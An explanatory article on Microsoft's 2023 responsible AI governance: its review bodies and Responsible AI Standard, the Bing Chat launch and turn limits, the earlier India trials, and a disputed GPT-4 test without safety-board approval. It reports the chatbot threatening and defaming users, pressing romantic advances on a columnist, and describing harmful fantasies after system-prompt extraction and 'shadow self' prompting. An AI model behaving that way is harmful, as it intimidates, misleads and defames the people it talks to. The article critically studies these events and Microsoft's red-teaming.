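# Criticism of Microsoft's Responsible AI Governance in 2023: Bing Chat and the Ethics Team Layoffs

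## Microsoft's responsible AI bodies and what each could decide

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its Bing search engine. It was built on a language model from OpenAI, an AI developer in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some of its first users. On 6 March Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product teams turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) suggested that Microsoft must have asked itself whether a company can focus too much on AI ethics. Critics concluded from the two events that Microsoft was putting speed ahead of its own rules. Microsoft replied that it had assessed Bing Chat carefully and had moved its responsible AI work into the product groups.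 Much of this dispute is about whether anyone inside Microsoft had the authority to slow or change a release.

"Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for the steps it takes to make its AI systems uphold its principles. The program is partly a response to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took down within a day because it was imitating the abuse that users sent it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*).

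By early 2023, Microsoft's responsible AI program had a committee, an office, a rulebook, a council and a network of staff in the product groups. Bodies like these can advise a product team, set requirements for it, or block its release. Microsoft's published accounts are much clearer about advice and requirements than about blocking releases.

### Who advised, who required and who decided

The oldest body is the Aether Committee, whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft's research labs, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president, and chaired it. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) dates the founding to 2016. The timeline in its *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI* (2023) gives 2017, as does Smith's history of the program in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), published five days before Bing Chat launched.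 The *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website probably explains the difference, since it dates the co-founding to 2016 but counts 2017 as the committee's first year. This makes 2017 the better date for when the committee began working. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, credited the committee to Smith and Harry Shum, who ran the AI and research division, and did not name Horvitz.

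Aether advised the Senior Leadership Team, made up of chief executive Satya Nadella and the other top executives. In a 2018 statement to CIO Dive, Microsoft said it had created the committee to "identify, study and recommend" policies and practices. For a time, Aether also had a role closer to deciding whether applications could be deployed. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. Applications that met them were to go through a special review before deployment, and Horvitz listed "potential gating" among the outcomes. Microsoft moved that review out of Aether in 2019, and the committee then concentrated on advising on new and difficult questions.

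Aether also helped write the six principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The principles do not specify who may stop a product that falls short of them.

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, reviewed sensitive uses. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, led the office and reported to Smith, as she wrote in Microsoft's May 2023 post *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. Her staff also wrote the company-wide rules, organized training and worked on public policy. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, also from May 2023, the office's Sensitive Uses team ended each review by issuing requirements "for the project to move forward". Read literally, this means a project that ignored the requirements could not proceed. But the description does not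 cover the most important case here, in which a senior product executive disagrees with the office and wants to ship anyway.

In a training unit for other organizations, Microsoft calls its Senior Leadership Team "the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel, and significant" AI matters. So the power to block existed, and for the biggest decisions it lay with the same executives who set the company's commercial strategy.

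Between the office and those executives stood the Responsible AI Council. Smith and Scott chaired it, and its members included people from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI as well as the engineering and business leaders who had to carry out the rules. A committee of Microsoft's board, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, oversaw the whole program. *Governing AI* presents the council as a forum for "leadership alignment and accountability" and mentions no vote on releases and no sign-off. Whether the council as a body could block a product is therefore not on the public record, though its two chairs presumably could have done so in their own right. Crampton regarded the joint chairmanship as proof of commitment from the top. It also meant that Scott, who set Microsoft's technology vision, helped to lead the body that was supposed to check how the company carried it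 out. (For the most advanced models there was a further body, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft shared with OpenAI.)

The rest of the system sat inside the product groups. In a 2021 account of the program, Microsoft compared it to a hub with spokes, a design borrowed from its privacy and security work. The hub consisted of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering group that built tools for the other teams. The spokes were "champions", employees in engineering and sales whose leaders appointed them to spot problems and pass them on, in addition to their full-time jobs. Microsoft's training unit describes them as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". An undated page, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, adds that champions review the impact assessments of new systems, which would give them some say over approval, but it may describe a later arrangement. The evidence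 from around 2023 suggests that champions could advise and escalate. Champions who objected to a product were also objecting to the plans of the group that had appointed them.

### An imagined product under the Standard

The Responsible AI Standard was the rulebook these people shared. Microsoft issued a first version internally in the fall of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, which found it too open-ended. In CTech's *Bird's eye view*, Sarah Bird, who ran the engineering side of the program, said the first version was "not very actionable" and amounted to telling teams to make the system fair. Microsoft (2022) made the second version public in June of that year. It groups 17 goals under the six principles, and most of the goals have numbered requirements. This version was in force when Bing Chat came out.

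Suppose a Microsoft team wants to build a chatbot that explains discharge instructions to hospital patients. The team must first complete an impact assessment, normally while it is still defining the product. It writes down who will use the chatbot and for what, who else it could affect, how it could fail and how people might misuse it. In its guide to the assessment, Microsoft (2022) suggests that teams imagine "a very negative news story about the system". The team then has to "secure all required approvals" from named reviewers before development starts. This is the strictest approval requirement in the Standard. However, the reviewers come from the compliance process of the team's own organization, and the public text, which Microsoft edited for release, does not state how senior or independent they are.

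Next the team checks its product against the three triggers for a sensitive use:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- a risk of significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction of human rights

Bad medical advice can injure people, so the team must report the chatbot to the Office of Responsible AI. The team initially makes this judgment itself, so one that overlooked or chose to ignore a risk might never contact the office, although a champion or any other employee could also flag the product. After a report, the office's specialists review the assessment with the team, consult experts elsewhere in the company and take novel or high-impact cases to a wider panel. They then set requirements specific to the product.

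To plan mitigations, the team next lists each potential harm in a table, beside the goal in the Standard that addresses it and a plan for meeting that goal. Microsoft's guide gives the example of software that predicts how long patients will stay in the hospital. Patients with low incomes may have left early in the past because they could not afford to stay, so the software could learn to predict short stays for them and leave them without a bed. The guide's remedy is to compare predictions across income groups and redesign the system if they differ. The team must also plan for failures it has not foreseen by documenting how it would withdraw the whole system or switch off single features, and how long each would take.

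Before release, the team updates its impact assessment and tests the chatbot against "Responsible Release Criteria", the thresholds it has set for itself under several of the goals. Suppose the chatbot misses one because patients in the tests cannot tell when its answers are unreliable. The Standard then requires the team to consult its reviewers, and for a sensitive use also the Office of Responsible AI, and to write "a plan detailing how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". This wording leaves room to release the chatbot with the gap still open. In one situation, when a sensitive use needs stricter quality controls than the system's ordinary uses and the system fails the extra evaluation, the office itself reviews the results and decides "how to proceed".

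The Standard is even less strict about harms caused by a chatbot's words. One of its fairness goals covers output that stereotypes or demeans groups of people, and Bird singled out this type of fairness as the one that matters for generative AI. Teams must test for such output, try to reduce it and tell customers about the remaining risk. Unlike the other two fairness goals, this one does not require teams to set release criteria. Microsoft said it expected less here because methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than methods for, say, equalizing error rates between groups. That was a fair description of the field in 2022, but it meant that a team building a chatbot had fewer fixed thresholds to meet in an area where the techniques were weak.

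Microsoft also defended this flexibility more generally, arguing that no set of rules written in advance can cover every use of AI. It therefore relied on the Office of Responsible AI to review risky uses case by case. That is a reasonable way to run a program across thousands of products, but the outcome depends on how the reviewers use their discretion and whether executives back them when a review is inconvenient.

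### Aether's record before 2023

The best-known evidence that executives backed the reviewers comes from a lecture Horvitz gave at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018. *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (Boyle, 2018) reports that he said Aether "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off". He added that in other sales Microsoft had written limits into the terms of use, such as a ban on face recognition. He did not name any customers or say how much the sales were worth.

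A year later, Smith told a Stanford conference that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns*, 2019). The technology had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so Microsoft expected it to get innocent women and members of minorities held for questioning. Smith said the company had also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across a capital city.

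Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes what appears to be the same police case, or a very similar one, with a more mixed result. The agency had asked for face recognition in three settings: traffic stops, check-in at prisons, and the movement of prisoners inside them. Aether's working group on sensitive uses rejected the use in traffic stops as premature. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on the condition that humans kept control of the system and the customer trained its staff. The working group clearly did more than give opinions here, even if the Senior Leadership Team formally decided novel, high-impact cases.

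It is hard to judge how typical such refusals were. Microsoft reported more than 200 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2019 and early 2021, and more than 600 by May 2023. It did not say in either announcement how many ended in a refusal, or in changes that cost the company anything.

There was little outside scrutiny. Jessica Cussins Newman, of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, made Aether one of three case studies in a 2020 report on how organizations put AI principles into practice. According to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, she drew partly on interviews with the organizations' leaders, including Horvitz, so her study was independently written but relied partly on the committee's own chair. She credited Aether with showing the value of ethical leadership from the top.

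The hardest test in the study was a military contract worth $10 billion, which Microsoft won in 2019, to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing system. Some people doubted that Aether had any influence on the decision. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), a summary of the study, reports that the committee never published an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Microsoft held that its principles did not rule out military work so long as the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. VentureBeat gives the committee more credit, reporting that it helped shape Microsoft's internal policy on defense contracts. Wright concluded that Aether's "true impact is still to be seen".

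All of these cases concern customers, and turning away a buyer is easier than holding back one's own product. When it announced the second Standard, Microsoft (2022) also said it was retiring the features of its Face service meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age, and that, after a sensitive-use review, it had restricted access to a voice-cloning tool. Aether also studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code, months before its general release and gave the product team guidance. These constraints on Microsoft's own products count against the view that the program was only for show. But the face and voice services were specialized tools for developers, and Horvitz mentions guidance but no delay in his account of the Copilot study. By early 2023, Microsoft had published no example of its responsible AI staff holding up a major consumer launch that the top executives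 wanted.

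## What Bing Chat did after its launch and how Microsoft responded

Bing Chat's language model could search the web, read the results and write an answer with links to its sources. Before each conversation, Microsoft gave it a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions to, for example, be entertaining, support factual statements with search results and decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. A separate filter could delete a reply seconds after it appeared. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the model was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when Bing Chat came out.

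A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, based on all the text it has been given. The system prompt is only part of that text, so the model can depart from it. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) showed this with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which agreed never to reply "two bits" but did so as soon as McGregor typed "Shave and a haircut".

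Microsoft opened Bing Chat as a preview with a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). Within about a week it had testers in more than 169 countries. At first, testers could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

### Factual errors and hostile replies

Some of Bing Chat's failures were ordinary factual errors. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a running account of the first days, described how Dmitri Brereton had checked the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration. Brereton found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. It also gave a competitor's earnings per share as $1.65 when they were $2.00. Microsoft had acknowledged that the product would get some facts wrong, and it now planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about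 financial figures.

The hostility was more surprising. On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was December 2022. It gave the current date correctly, then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. When the user kept disagreeing, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and offered a button for admitting the mistake and apologizing. Willison thought the screenshots were genuine because they resembled what other testers were posting, but The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* called the conversation "alleged".

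Around the same time, several users got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt, including its code name, Sydney. One of them, a student in Germany named Marvin von Hagen, then asked Bing Chat for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web for his name, found what he had posted about its rules, and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It also said that its rules were more important than not harming him, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

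Bing Chat was similarly hostile to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press. As O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

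The best-known conversation was on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to Bing Chat for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) appeared on 16 February, along with the transcript. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress, and urged it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It said it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When he pressed it further, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and the filter deleted the message. After about an hour, it said it was Sydney and loved him. Roose tried to change the subject, but the chatbot told him that he did not love his wife. It helped him choose a garden rake when he asked for advice, then declared its love again.

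Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and he had more or less asked for the dark fantasies. He is harder to blame for the declarations of love, which he had not requested and tried to stop. McGregor argued that every reply in the transcript followed from the hidden instructions, the earlier messages or the way people talk on the internet. He may well be right about the mechanism, but his explanation also means that a user could set off this behavior without intending to.

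Some of the chatbot's hostility followed from its factual errors. It became hostile in the Avatar conversation when the user corrected it, and in O'Brien's when he asked about its mistakes. A more accurate chatbot would have had fewer of these arguments. But the threat to von Hagen and the advances to Roose did not start from a factual error, so better search data would not have prevented them.

### Microsoft's explanation and the alternatives

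Microsoft gave its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge* on the night of 15 February, a few hours before Roose's column appeared. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its "designed tone". It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added that the mirroring required "a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

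This explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation fairly well, but not the other cases. In the excerpts Willison published from the Avatar conversation, the chatbot accused the user of wasting its time at about the user's eighth message, though the real number may be somewhat higher because Willison quoted only highlights. The user contradicted the chatbot but stayed polite, so it also had little hostility to mirror. O'Brien got defensive replies after "just a handful of questions", and the chatbot threatened von Hagen in reply to a single message.

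Long conversations were not especially rare either. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so about one in ten had 15 or more. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also objected to the word "tone". He told O'Brien it was "disingenuous" to describe the failures that way when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

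ChatGPT used similar technology but was much less likely than Bing Chat to insult people. Outsiders could only guess why, partly because Microsoft would not discuss Bing Chat's training data (Allyn, 2023, *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*).

A common guess was that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people pick out a model's better replies and the model learns to write more like them. OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on the system prompt instead. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, leaned toward the same view in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, but warned that he had no inside information. Microsoft never confirmed this, but it is still the most plausible guess because it would explain hostility in both short and long conversations.

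*Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used GPT-4, which supports the idea of a newer and more capable model but does not establish that the model's size made the behavior harder to remove.

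Other explanations account for less of the evidence. Willison proposed that in long conversations the system prompt had dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This could explain Roose's conversation but hardly von Hagen's. Narayanan pointed to the abusive online discussions that were probably in the training data. But *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post from that week in which OpenAI explained that it had also trained ChatGPT on text from the internet, so the data alone cannot account for the difference between the two chatbots.

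Bing Chat's access to search probably contributed too. It could look up what people had written about it, and in von Hagen's case it used what it found to make a personal threat.

### The turn limits and what they cost

Microsoft kept Bing Chat running but restricted it, whereas it had taken Tay down within a day. On 16 February it released an update intended to improve long conversations. The next day it announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Willison noticed that the chatbot had also begun to refuse questions about itself.

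The cap ruled out another conversation like Roose's, and it would probably have ended the Avatar argument before it turned nasty. It would not have stopped the threat to von Hagen, because that came in the first reply, but the new refusals might have stopped it. Neither measure required Microsoft to change the underlying model.

The limits on chat length hurt people who used the chatbot for longer tasks. Microsoft had said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Four days later, on 21 February, it acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively. It raised the limits slightly and promised to raise them further.

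About a week after that, Microsoft let users choose the chatbot's tone. "Precise" gave short answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer, more descriptive answers, and "Balanced" was in between. Microsoft said the same update also improved behaviors that had needlessly constrained replies or made them "appear defensive or adversarial". This addressed the hostility more directly than the caps did, but Microsoft did not explain what it had changed.

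Microsoft then quickly raised the chat limits, according to Neowin (*Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023), Windows Central (*Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*), OnMSFT (2023) and Tech Newsday (*Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit | gHacks |
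| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Windows Central |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | OnMSFT |
| 31 March (reported) | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |

By the end of March, users could again go past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had located the problem. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who announced the 15-turn limit on Twitter, did not mention any test of longer conversations. Outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had fixed the model or decided to accept the remaining risk. Microsoft's February posts about the caps were written on behalf of the Bing team and do not mention the Office of Responsible AI, so they do not show whether the office had any say in the caps.

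### The argument over testing in public

Microsoft responded that it had released Bing Chat as a limited preview to find faults like these. Kevin Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi made the same case to NPR later in February and called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples". The preview had by then reached a million testers. Microsoft also reported that 71 percent of user ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. A GeekWire reporter who used the chatbot every day found that the figure matched his experience and thought that the coverage, including his own, risked dwelling on unusual cases.

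Scott's argument had some support from a competitor. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a conference on 14 February that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of what it can do. He meant unexpected abilities, such as writing code for websites, and he found this worrying. Still, a large and varied group of users will try things that no test team has thought of.

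In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 5 March and transcribed in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Brad Smith said that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of prompting Microsoft had not anticipated. He emphasized that "we were able to fix the problem in 24 hours" and denied that Microsoft had released the product too soon. His interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had tried the chatbot before and after the change and complained that it was no longer fun.

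The figure of 24 hours is about right if counted from the publication of Roose's column, since the cap followed a day later. It may also fit the interval between Scott's interview with Roose on 15 February and the update on the 16th. But Microsoft imposed the cap five days after the Avatar conversation. Smith also leaves out the people who met hostility after a few messages. Microsoft did respond fast by the standards of most software companies, but calling a limit on conversation length a "fix" overstates what it did.

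The 71 percent figure has a similar weakness. It measured whether people liked the answers they rated, so it could be high even if Bing Chat occasionally accused a user of murder.

Critics replied that Microsoft was using the public as testers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told The Washington Post that companies were using people "as subjects in an experiment" whose outcome they did not know. Narayanan said it was irresponsible to release the chatbot so quickly. He was more sympathetic in NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). He granted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, and that it is "very unclear" where to draw the line.

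The preview's limits partly address this criticism, because testers had chosen to join and Microsoft could change the product while they used it. But the preview was open to ordinary consumers, Microsoft advertised it heavily, and one of its executives said that "multiple millions" were on the waiting list. The chatbot could also defame people who had not agreed to take part.

Scott's word "impossible" was also too strong. Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not held hours-long conversations with the chatbot about personal matters during development, which suggests that nobody had tried. On 21 February Microsoft said only that internal testing would not "typically" find such sessions. McMillan, in *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end*, suggested that the company pause the product and do the lab work. The Avatar conversation is the strongest evidence against Scott's claim, since a tester could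 have found the fault by asking about a film and disagreeing with the answer. How much Microsoft could have foreseen also depends on its earlier trials in India and on a warning from OpenAI.

Microsoft could have launched Bing Chat with a cap of five turns per conversation and raised it as evidence came in, even if some faults appear only with many users. It did roughly this from 17 February onward, after launching with no cap.

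## What Microsoft tested, knew and approved before the launch

Microsoft tested Bing Chat for several months before the launch, with help from specialists in AI harms. Brad Smith described this work on 2 February 2023. In early summer 2022, a small group of executives and responsible AI experts at Microsoft had begun using new technology from OpenAI. A multidisciplinary team then worked with OpenAI to study how the technology behaved without added safeguards. The team identified some well-known risks, such as text that perpetuates stereotypes and false statements that sound convincing. Researchers, policy experts and engineers then studied the possible harms, built tools to measure them and tried ways to reduce them. Smith wrote that much of this work was "without precedent".

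### How Microsoft tested the chatbot

Microsoft issued *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on its responsible AI approach to the product, in February and updated it in April. The April version dates the first tests of GPT-4 to late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI "red-teamed" the model, meaning testers deliberately tried to make it produce harmful replies. Another team later did several rounds of red teaming on Bing Chat itself, and other testers looked for faults without acting as attackers.

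Red teaming can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it will happen. To estimate that, Microsoft simulated conversations:

1. Responsible AI experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to particular types of harmful content.
2. A second chatbot, playing the user, followed the templates in conversations with Bing Chat.
3. GPT-4 labeled the transcripts, using guidelines adapted from the ones that expert linguists follow. Microsoft refined the guidelines until GPT-4 and human labelers largely agreed.
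4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing Chat avoided harmful content.

Microsoft could repeat the process each time it changed the product. Some of the expertise behind it predated Bing Chat. The research lead for the work on harmful content said in a Microsoft Research podcast that their applied science team had spent eight months on a framework for measuring fairness-related harms by the time development of Bing Chat began.

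This was serious work, but simulated conversations only cover situations that somebody has thought to write a template for. A template about self-harm or hate speech would not reveal what the chatbot does when a user politely insists that the year is 2023. The paper includes no scores and no threshold that Bing Chat had to reach before release. It is also unclear how much of the system existed on 7 February, because the paper's April version describes an "updated" one.

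Microsoft expected factual errors but, by its own account, did not foresee the hostility. The paper reports that "early evaluations" had found unsupported statements to be more common in answers about topics such as company earnings and precise dates. The mistakes in the Gap demonstration and the Avatar conversation concerned these two topics, although the paper does not say whether the evaluations came before or after the launch. Microsoft writes that it learned "during the preview period" that very long chats could produce replies that did not fit the intended tone.

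The paper mentions Aether and the Office of Responsible AI in only one sentence, which lists them with Microsoft Research and the engineering teams among the experts Microsoft developed the product "in partnership with." The paper does not name anyone who approved the release, or mention a sensitive-use review or the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says it followed its Responsible AI Standard, so the Bing team presumably completed an impact assessment and got the approvals the Standard requires. But the paper does not reveal whether the Office of Responsible AI set any conditions for the launch, or what would have happened if the Bing team had not met them.

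### What employees told The New York Times

In April 2023 The New York Times published a less flattering account, which Communications Today reproduced in full as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The Times had interviewed 15 current and former Microsoft and Google employees and seen internal documents. It reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in writing ten months before March 2023 (about May 2022) that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of society.

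These warnings show that some staff had doubts about the project from early on. They were about effects on society, so they are not evidence that anyone predicted the threats to users that made Bing Chat notorious. They also came a few months before the date Microsoft gives for its first tests of GPT-4, so the employees were probably judging an earlier model or the technology in general.

The Times reported that, according to five current and former employees, Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the policies of the Office of Responsible AI. If they were right, the Standard's detailed requirements are weak evidence of what Microsoft did in practice. But the Times did not report which policies they meant or whether their claim applied to Bing Chat.

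Three people involved in the work said ethics experts working on the chatbot had asked what data OpenAI used to develop its systems and did not get answers, even though transparency is one of Microsoft's principles. Another person said some employees thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong.

Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, answered some of these points better than others:

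| Criticism | Crampton's reply |
|---|---|
| Microsoft released the chatbot despite written warnings | Six years of work on AI ethics let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully" |
| Microsoft enforced its rules unevenly | No specific reply in the article, beyond a "steadfast" commitment to responsible AI |
| Ethics experts could not learn about the training data | Experts from across Microsoft worked on Bing, and "key people" had access to the data |
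| A chatbot that makes mistakes does not belong in a search engine | Linking the chatbot to search results made it more accurate |

Her reply about the training data does not contradict the complaint, because the key people may not have included the ethics experts who asked. Her reply about search is partly reasonable. A model that can read current web pages should make fewer mistakes than one that relies on memory, but Bing Chat still made up figures in the launch demonstration. Her replies do not answer the charge of uneven enforcement, which matters most for Microsoft's governance.

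The article covers reviewers at Google in more detail. In March 2023, two of them recommended that the company not release its chatbot, Bard, and their director removed the recommendation from the document. She told the Times that Bard was only an experiment and that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. The article describes no similar recommendation at Microsoft, possibly because nobody there formally advised against the launch or because the Times did not find out about it.

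Microsoft seems to have made the commercial decision early. According to the Times, Satya Nadella decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and then pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft began testing GPT-4 late that summer. So the reviewers probably worked on making a chatbot safer and had little opportunity to argue against building one.

The most quoted evidence of haste is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, sent in March 2023, a month after Bing Chat's release. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later", and that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a margin of weeks. The email is good evidence of how at least one executive thought about the race with Google, but it cannot have caused the February release.

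### The trials in India

Microsoft had also tested a chatbot named Sydney on the public before February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported on a complaint that a user posted on Microsoft's public support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* was among the reports that drew attention to the post in February. The user had been arguing with a chatbot called "Sidney". In the excerpt Willison copied, the chatbot told the user "You are either desperate or delusional" and said that its creator was too busy and important to talk.

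This closely resembles what testers saw three months later. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said Microsoft had received no such feedback from its trials. He later corrected himself and said the company had missed some cases, Semafor reported.

Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a version of this statement that says only that the tests began "more than a year ago". Both can be true, but the vaguer version doesn't show that Microsoft had had more than two years to learn from users. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that the company also ran tests in Indonesia.

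The Decoder said in its headline that Microsoft had known about the problem, and Gary Marcus, another critic, made a similar case in a timeline reproduced in beSpacific's *What did they know, and when did they know it*. The timeline begins with Tay and ends with the November complaint. Willison was more charitable. He suspected that nobody on the relevant teams had seen the complaint, because it was so strange and hard to follow that it was never escalated.

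Willison's version is more likely, since it fits Parakhin's correction and a single forum post is easy to overlook. It is still awkward for Microsoft, whose main defense of the early release was that only real users could reveal such faults. At least one real user had already found and reported the fault during Microsoft's testing in India, and more public testing does not help if nobody reads the reports.

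The phrase "earlier models" partly excuses Microsoft, since engineers might reasonably have expected GPT-4 to behave better than older models. But if the Bing team had known about the complaint, it would have had good reason to test how the new model handled an argument.

Semafor also criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing the trials or what it had learned from them. It considered such disclosure the bare minimum under the company's own principle of transparency, but acknowledged that Microsoft had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics. Disclosure might also have allowed outside researchers to look for complaints before the launch.

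### The Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 test

A separate dispute concerns a 2022 test in India that reportedly used an early version of GPT-4. The test matters more for governance than the older trials because Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body to review such models before users got access.

Microsoft (2023) described this body, the Deployment Safety Board, in a response to the British government dated 26 October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release and before "downstream deployment", which would include adding it to a product such as Bing. As part of the review, the board examined the model's capabilities. Microsoft said the two companies had set up the process in 2021, well before any law required one, and had used it for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

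In principle, the board was the strongest check on Bing Chat because it included a second company with its own reputation to protect, whereas the Office of Responsible AI answered to Microsoft's president. But Microsoft's statement gives no date for the review of GPT-4, so it does not establish that the board approved the model before Bing Chat came out.

Several accounts agree that Microsoft tested the model in India without the board's approval:

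- The New York Times reported the allegation in June 2024, in an article about OpenAI employees who accused their company of recklessness and secrecy.
- Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, included it in a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his board of directors about the test.
- Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an article shared on Readwise, that an OpenAI employee had asked one of the directors in December 2022 whether she knew about "the breach" in India. They write that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" there without completing a required safety review.
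- Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about it in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it.

These accounts are not fully independent, because all seem to rely on people from OpenAI, some of whom had fallen out with Altman. Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. The jury decided the case on time limits for suing, so it made no finding about the test.

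Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, but no other account supports that timing. As Madhyamam describes it, Microsoft confirmed only that it had used the model, so the claim that it had no approval still rests on what the people from OpenAI said.

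Microsoft probably gave users access to an early GPT-4 without the review that its agreement with OpenAI called for. Farrow and Marantz call the review "required", and the employee who spoke of a "breach" evidently agreed. One could argue, however, that a limited test is not a "release" and so did not need a review.

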